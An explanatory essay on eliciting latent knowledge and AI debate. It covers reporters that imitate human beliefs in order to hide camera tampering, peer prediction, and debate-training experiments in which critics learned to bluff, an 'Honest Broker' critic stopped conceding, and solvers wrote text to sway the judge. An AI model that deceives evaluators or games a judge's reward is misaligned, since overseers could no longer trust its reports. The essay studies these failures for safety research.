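*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme case in which an AI system has information that people lack and consistent answers can hide it. The system operates a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good.

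Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The predictor must account for the tampering to forecast that picture correctly, so the information is somewhere inside it. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure what happened.

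Two different reporters would do equally well in this training because both answer every simple case correctly. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If somebody tampers with the camera in a way that people would miss, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

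Installing more cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues think this may fail against a very capable system. They don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system learns to fool the sensors.

### Why debate does not separate the two reporters

A second AI system could tell people about the tampering. But in a debate with assigned sides, whatever had happened to the diamond, one debater would say the camera is wrong and the other would say it is right. People who could not tell which debater to believe would be in the same position as the judge who could not see the coin.

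Christiano and colleagues consider a much more favourable case, in which debate and similar methods produce assistants that honestly explain whatever they can. People could then correctly label harder cases, including some that would otherwise have fooled them. But a reporter could learn to say what a person with such assistants would believe. This reporter would differ from the direct translator only when tampering fooled even those people, so they could not label these cases correctly.

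This argument assumes some knowledge remains out of reach. Christiano and colleagues think it might, because training a network on data may take fewer resources than working out the same knowledge in a form people can understand. With unlimited computing power, the assistants might eventually explain everything, but the researchers want a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the original system.

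"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who only considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, but the operator knows the right answer. The operator's labels therefore expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. They don't expose one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses, and that reporter would still fail if the AI system found a weakness that depended on physics nobody understood.

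### Comparing answers across cases

Developers may be able to detect a human simulator by comparing its answers to similar cases. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the camera reveals the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably describing what people can see. Developers could penalise this pattern even though each answer looks reasonable by itself.

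Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to look consistent under whatever tests people can apply. They suspect that some false set of answers will always pass, since otherwise the tests alone would determine the truth. They also argue that finding such answers may sometimes take less computation than translating honestly, because the difficulty of passing depends mainly on how people reason, while the difficulty of translating grows with the predictor's complexity. But they describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think that some test might make honesty take much less computation than deception.

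The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* group about 90 percent of them into families and describe a way each family might fail. The table shows four of the families.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that differ between situations that look identical on camera | A direct translator can tell them apart | A reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video |
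| Penalise sudden changes in answers when the situation barely changes | A human simulator switches when tampering becomes too quick to see | The predictor's own internal state may change abruptly |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | True answers carry useful information | A reporter hides information in its wording or in arbitrary answers |
| Compress the predictor's state so that nobody can reconstruct the video from it | A reporter can no longer work out what people would see | The compressed version may store what people would believe |

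In the second proposal, thieves put a false picture in front of the camera more and more quickly, taking 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter. Eventually they do it between two frames of the video. Little has changed in the vault, but a human simulator suddenly switches its answer from "stolen" to "safe". It is hard to decide when two situations are close, though. If the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning.

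Consistency requirements proved most useful for the third proposal. If developers strip out differences in wording and require all the answers to fit together, a reporter can't make up each answer separately, and hiding information may take much more computation. But consistency doesn't constrain answers about facts that don't affect anything else people observe, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Whether someone tampered with the camera can be another such fact.

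The Alignment Research Center looked for failures by reasoning about hypothetical systems instead of training real ones. Its counterexamples show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail.

### A proof about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about part of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the AI system believes is most probable, whether or not it is true. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer its evaluator believes. The evaluator may be a person or a more elaborate procedure.

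In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes. An AI system trained on these labels could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's labels. Both policies earn the same reward in training, and they differ only later, when the system is given code with flaws the engineer would miss.

Friedl and colleagues show that if a training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator even when all the training feedback is correct. This can happen whenever the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside training. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the system can learn, every system that earns the highest reward is dishonest.

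A consistency test based only on answers is feedback on behaviour, so passing it cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest result is, and training methods may in practice favour honest systems for other reasons. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. The proof covers only questions about the values of particular variables, and assumes that people and the AI system divide up the world in the same way. Friedl and colleagues warn that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

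### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction is an attempt to use agreement more carefully. It rewards a reporter whose answer helps predict another reporter's answer to the same question, so nobody needs to know the right answer. A simple version scores two reporters by how often their answers match on the same case, minus how often one reporter's answer on one case matches the other's on a different case. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from giving the same answer to every case.

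Suppose half of a large set of barn fires were arson. Two reporters study the evidence separately, and each judges 80 percent of the fires correctly, with independent errors. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| What both reporters do | Agreement on the same fire | Agreement on different fires | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
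| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "arson" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they believe | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Say "arson" if the fire's case number is odd | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If one reporter is honest, the other does best by being honest too. Ignoring the evidence would earn 0, and reporting the opposite would earn −0.18. But the reporters do just as well as two honest ones if both reverse their answers, and much better if both base their answers on the case numbers. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a rule, perhaps one based on the question's wording.

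*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests peer prediction on language models. Based on theory, its authors expected the scores to be meaningful only for models trained to earn them. But they found that such training changed ordinary models very little, so they tried scoring models as released. They scored Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using the smaller Mistral-7B as the only expert. Larger models received higher average scores across 85 subject areas, and scores tended to be higher in areas where accuracy was higher.

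This suggests that agreement can indicate quality when no participant has a reason to manipulate it. The researchers could confirm this because they had another measure of accuracy, and they were ranking models by their averages over many questions. A model with a high average can still be wrong about a particular fire, and the experiment doesn't show that the score would reveal the error. Debaters trained to win would also have more reason than ordinary models to find a shared rule.

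Questioning a single model has given mixed results. In simulations for *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one AI model questioned another about its answers to two sets of very difficult exam questions. Answers that survived questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. In two other tests, the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. The questioner could work through much of the reasoning in an exam answer, whereas a judge questioning Alice about the stranger would have only her replies.

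## What debaters learn when wins do not depend on checked facts

Most AI debaters in the experiments so far were ordinary models that researchers had asked, but not trained, to win. The honest side often did better, even in the debates about invented countries, where the judge could check nothing. Under the 2018 proposal, however, developers would train debaters on the judge's verdicts. Whether the honest side keeps its advantage under such training depends on where the advantage comes from.

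### Rules and habits

Some of honesty's advantage can come from the rules of the debate. If Alice invents a quotation and a program marks it as unverified, or if Bob points out an error in her arithmetic, she can lose the debate however well she writes. Training should preserve this advantage, because it makes Bob better at finding such errors and gives Alice a reason to avoid them.

Models' existing habits also affect how they debate. A tendency to avoid arguing for falsehoods, for example, may have led the dishonest side to concede key facts in the debate about the blockade. In their study of unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to reasoning that fitted its side, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise have ended up arguing for the same position in different words.

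Models can still argue for what they disbelieve. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models persuaded judges better when they argued for their own beliefs, but their arguments against those beliefs were rated higher in quality in pairwise comparisons. When the models could choose a side, they also tended to pick the one the judge seemed to favour over the one they believed.

A simple example shows how training could remove such a habit. Suppose Alice has to argue that somebody lit the barn fire, which is false, and that the judge can check nothing. She sounds doubtful in 60 percent of debates and firm in the other 40 percent, while Bob always sounds firm. The judge sides with her 20 percent of the time when she sounds doubtful and 50 percent of the time when she sounds firm, so she wins

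0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%

of the debates, and the judge is right 68 percent of the time. Training reinforces whatever Alice did in the debates she won, so she sounds firm more and more often. Once she always does, the judge is right only half the time. Nobody told Alice to deceive anyone, and nothing in the transcripts warns the judge that they have become less informative.

If the judge could check her claims, and firm falsehoods won only 5 percent of the time, the same training would discourage them. A debater free to choose its answer would learn to say that the hay caught fire by itself.

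### Training with verified quotations

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes how Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge. Two copies of the model took opposite sides and made two speeches each. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected final confidence in that side, and did not use the correct answers as a training signal.

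Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Similar training also made consultants more convincing, with the judge siding with them 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as before. The consultants quoted less, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained with. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who may have learned one judge's quirks.

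Refuting the opponent seems to have mattered little. In double consultancy, where each side makes one speech and cannot reply, the judge was 75 percent accurate, compared with 77 percent in debate. The debaters had mainly learned to show more evidence, which helped them win because the judge could rely on the quotations. If nobody could verify anything about the barn fire, the same training would reward whatever else persuaded the judge.

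### Better solutions and a misled judge

In 2026, another team posted early results on an online forum after training debaters on competition maths problems. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter model proposed a solution, another copy criticised it, and a smaller model judged whether it was right. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. With the smaller judge, their final accuracy fell between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one rewarded directly for correct answers. But the judge became less reliable and rejected more correct solutions over time, because the critic had learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

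Training can improve a proposer's accuracy even when the judge is often wrong, as long as correct answers win more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of incorrect ones. The proposer loses most debates either way, but wins four times as often with a correct solution. If the judge could not check the solutions at all, that difference could disappear, and the reward would no longer favour correct answers.

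The team blamed the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. The team reported only one training run per method, so the accuracy comparison is tentative.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a later, larger experiment on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the rewards. In reward hacking, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

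A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved difficult maths problems, and a second copy criticised the solutions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them for training only in a comparison run.

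| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic's 2-point gain recovered about 45 percent of the gap between using the judge alone and checking the answers directly. More importantly, the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write text aimed at influencing the judge rather than solving the problem, and the judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial.

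Developers without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked, and they could easily mistake the rising reward for progress. A method that stays accurate without anyone having to stop training at the right moment is therefore valuable, although the evidence comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one.

The researchers had to restrict the critic to get these results. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

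The contribution of the critic's own training is less clear. In preliminary trials, using a critic that did not learn worked no better than using no critic, so the researchers consider training both sides essential. But they also cite a separate experiment in which using a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little.

### Instructions that training overrode

The same experiment gives fairly direct evidence that rewards can remove an honest habit. The critic's usual instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic instructed to argue against the solution.

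Rewards could also override a dishonest instruction. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, but training raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. This supports the hope behind debate, but only where a correct answer makes winning easier.

When the judge could reason step by step, one of the critic's main strategies was to point out steps that the solver really had skipped or failed to justify. The researchers reduced the judge's ability to check claims by turning off this reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs about mistakes that did not exist, and these easily swayed the judge.

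When the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy under the weakened judge rose almost to the level reached under the stronger judge without replies. But the judge could read the solution, so a reply could draw attention back to it. In a debate about the barn fire with no surviving evidence, a reply to a bluff would be another claim the judge couldn't check.

Even a critic with the right incentive had trouble helping the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. When they rewarded it only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this well, so even in mathematics, recognizing whether a solution was right was easier than convincing the judge.

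All of these training experiments used questions whose answers the experimenters could check. Guan and Hou also used such questions in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained a version of prover-estimator debate on reasoning about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. None of the experiments shows what debaters learn when no judge or experimenter can establish the answer.

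### Persuading people who cannot tell what is accurate

Research on AI persuasion gives some idea of what might win such debates. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much the persuaders changed these ratings, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

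| Human persuaders | Change produced by the humans | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Further coaching narrowed AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI systems write at about the same speed and length as the human debaters.

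The number of claims seems to explain much of the difference in persuasiveness. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

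The researchers checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web. Participants hardly noticed the inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind.

These participants heard only one side, and the questions concerned policy rather than a single disputed fact. An opponent could have challenged the inaccurate claims. Equal word limits would also reduce the advantage of saying more, as they did for the critic in the maths experiment, but the limits would not help a judge tell which of the remaining claims are accurate.

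Conversations with AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people are not inherently less susceptible to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them. Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, which is encouraging for debate. However, many conspiracy theories can be corrected with public evidence, and there may be no such evidence about a fact that judges cannot observe.

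Telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The models' instructions and habits thus gave truth some protection. Training on a judge's verdicts could wear that protection away, as it wore away the effect of the honest critic's instructions.

### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one based on debate. It concerns an AI system that does research in an isolated data centre, where developers keep training it through debate while they use it. They have to defend four claims:

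- training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play
- when they play that well, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time
- the error rate stays low while the system is in use
- so few errors cannot add up to unacceptable harm

To support the first claim, developers need evidence that the debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn a higher reward. The sketch therefore can't rely on debaters avoiding bluffs, because good training will teach them to bluff if bluffing wins. UK AISI notes that more exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward itself is bad.

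The second claim depends on human judgments of leaf claims. The sketch assumes that random errors in these judgments will average out over training, but people's systematic errors must be limited. Because people could not judge every training debate themselves, an AI model simulates their judgments, and its errors must be similarly limited.

Developers could test people in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where they can compare the verdicts with the truth. According to the sketch, good results there may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, developers could check whether the verdicts looked reasonable and whether people showed known biases, but they might miss unidentified ones. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

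A system can have a low overall error rate and still be guessing about unobservable facts. If 2 percent of its answers concern such facts and half of those are wrong, they add only 1 percentage point to its error rate. The safety case can still hold when a few mistakes do little harm, but it gives a person no reason to believe the system's answer about the barn fire.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

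Developers might train debaters only on questions they can check, then use the debaters on the rest. This avoids rewarding bluffs about facts nobody can observe. It works if the debaters learn a general rule, such as saying what they believe, and keep following it when nobody can catch them breaking it.

There are some grounds for hope. UK AISI suggests that if developers could prove a low error rate, they should in practice give significant weight to the possibility that the system is close to fully aligned with their intentions. A debater that can't tell which questions a judge will be able to check also has a reason to be honest about all of them. Suppose a bluff raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points on uncheckable questions and lowers it by 60 points on checkable ones. If a share s of the training questions is checkable, honesty pays when

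0.6 × s > 0.2 × (1 − s)

which means that more than a quarter of the questions must be checkable. But a capable system may easily recognise that nobody can check who was in a farmyard on a particular night. It could then be honest about arithmetic and bluff about the fire, whatever the value of s.

Developers can't observe a system's beliefs directly, so during training they reward correct answers and hope this produces honesty. But Friedl and colleagues prove that a system can earn every available reward this way and still be dishonest about questions unlike those in its training.

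The maths experiment gives another reason for doubt. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded by a program that checked its answers did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the rewards. The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve maths problems, perhaps because a judge makes similar errors on many kinds of question. If a debater trained on maths then argued about the barn fire, its skill at persuading the judge might therefore transfer better than any tendency to be right.

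Even rewards based on checked answers can teach a model to bluff, meaning to make claims it cannot support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when this happens. It offers a way to predict bluffing before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small models on an artificial task, on computer code and on grade-school maths. Nobody knows whether the results hold for larger models or open-ended tasks.

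Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to subjects without checkable answers. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether debaters trained on checkable claims stay honest about uncheckable ones. Researchers could start with the hidden stories, training debaters with the quotation tool, then switching it off and counting how many quotations they invent. The researchers would still know which quotations were genuine, although the judge would not.

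The researchers could then continue training some of the debaters with the tool switched off. If invented quotations appeared only during this extra training, that would mean honesty carried over at first and the unchecked rewards then weakened it. The researchers would also have to vary whether the debaters know the tool is off, because a debater may be honest only while it expects to be checked.
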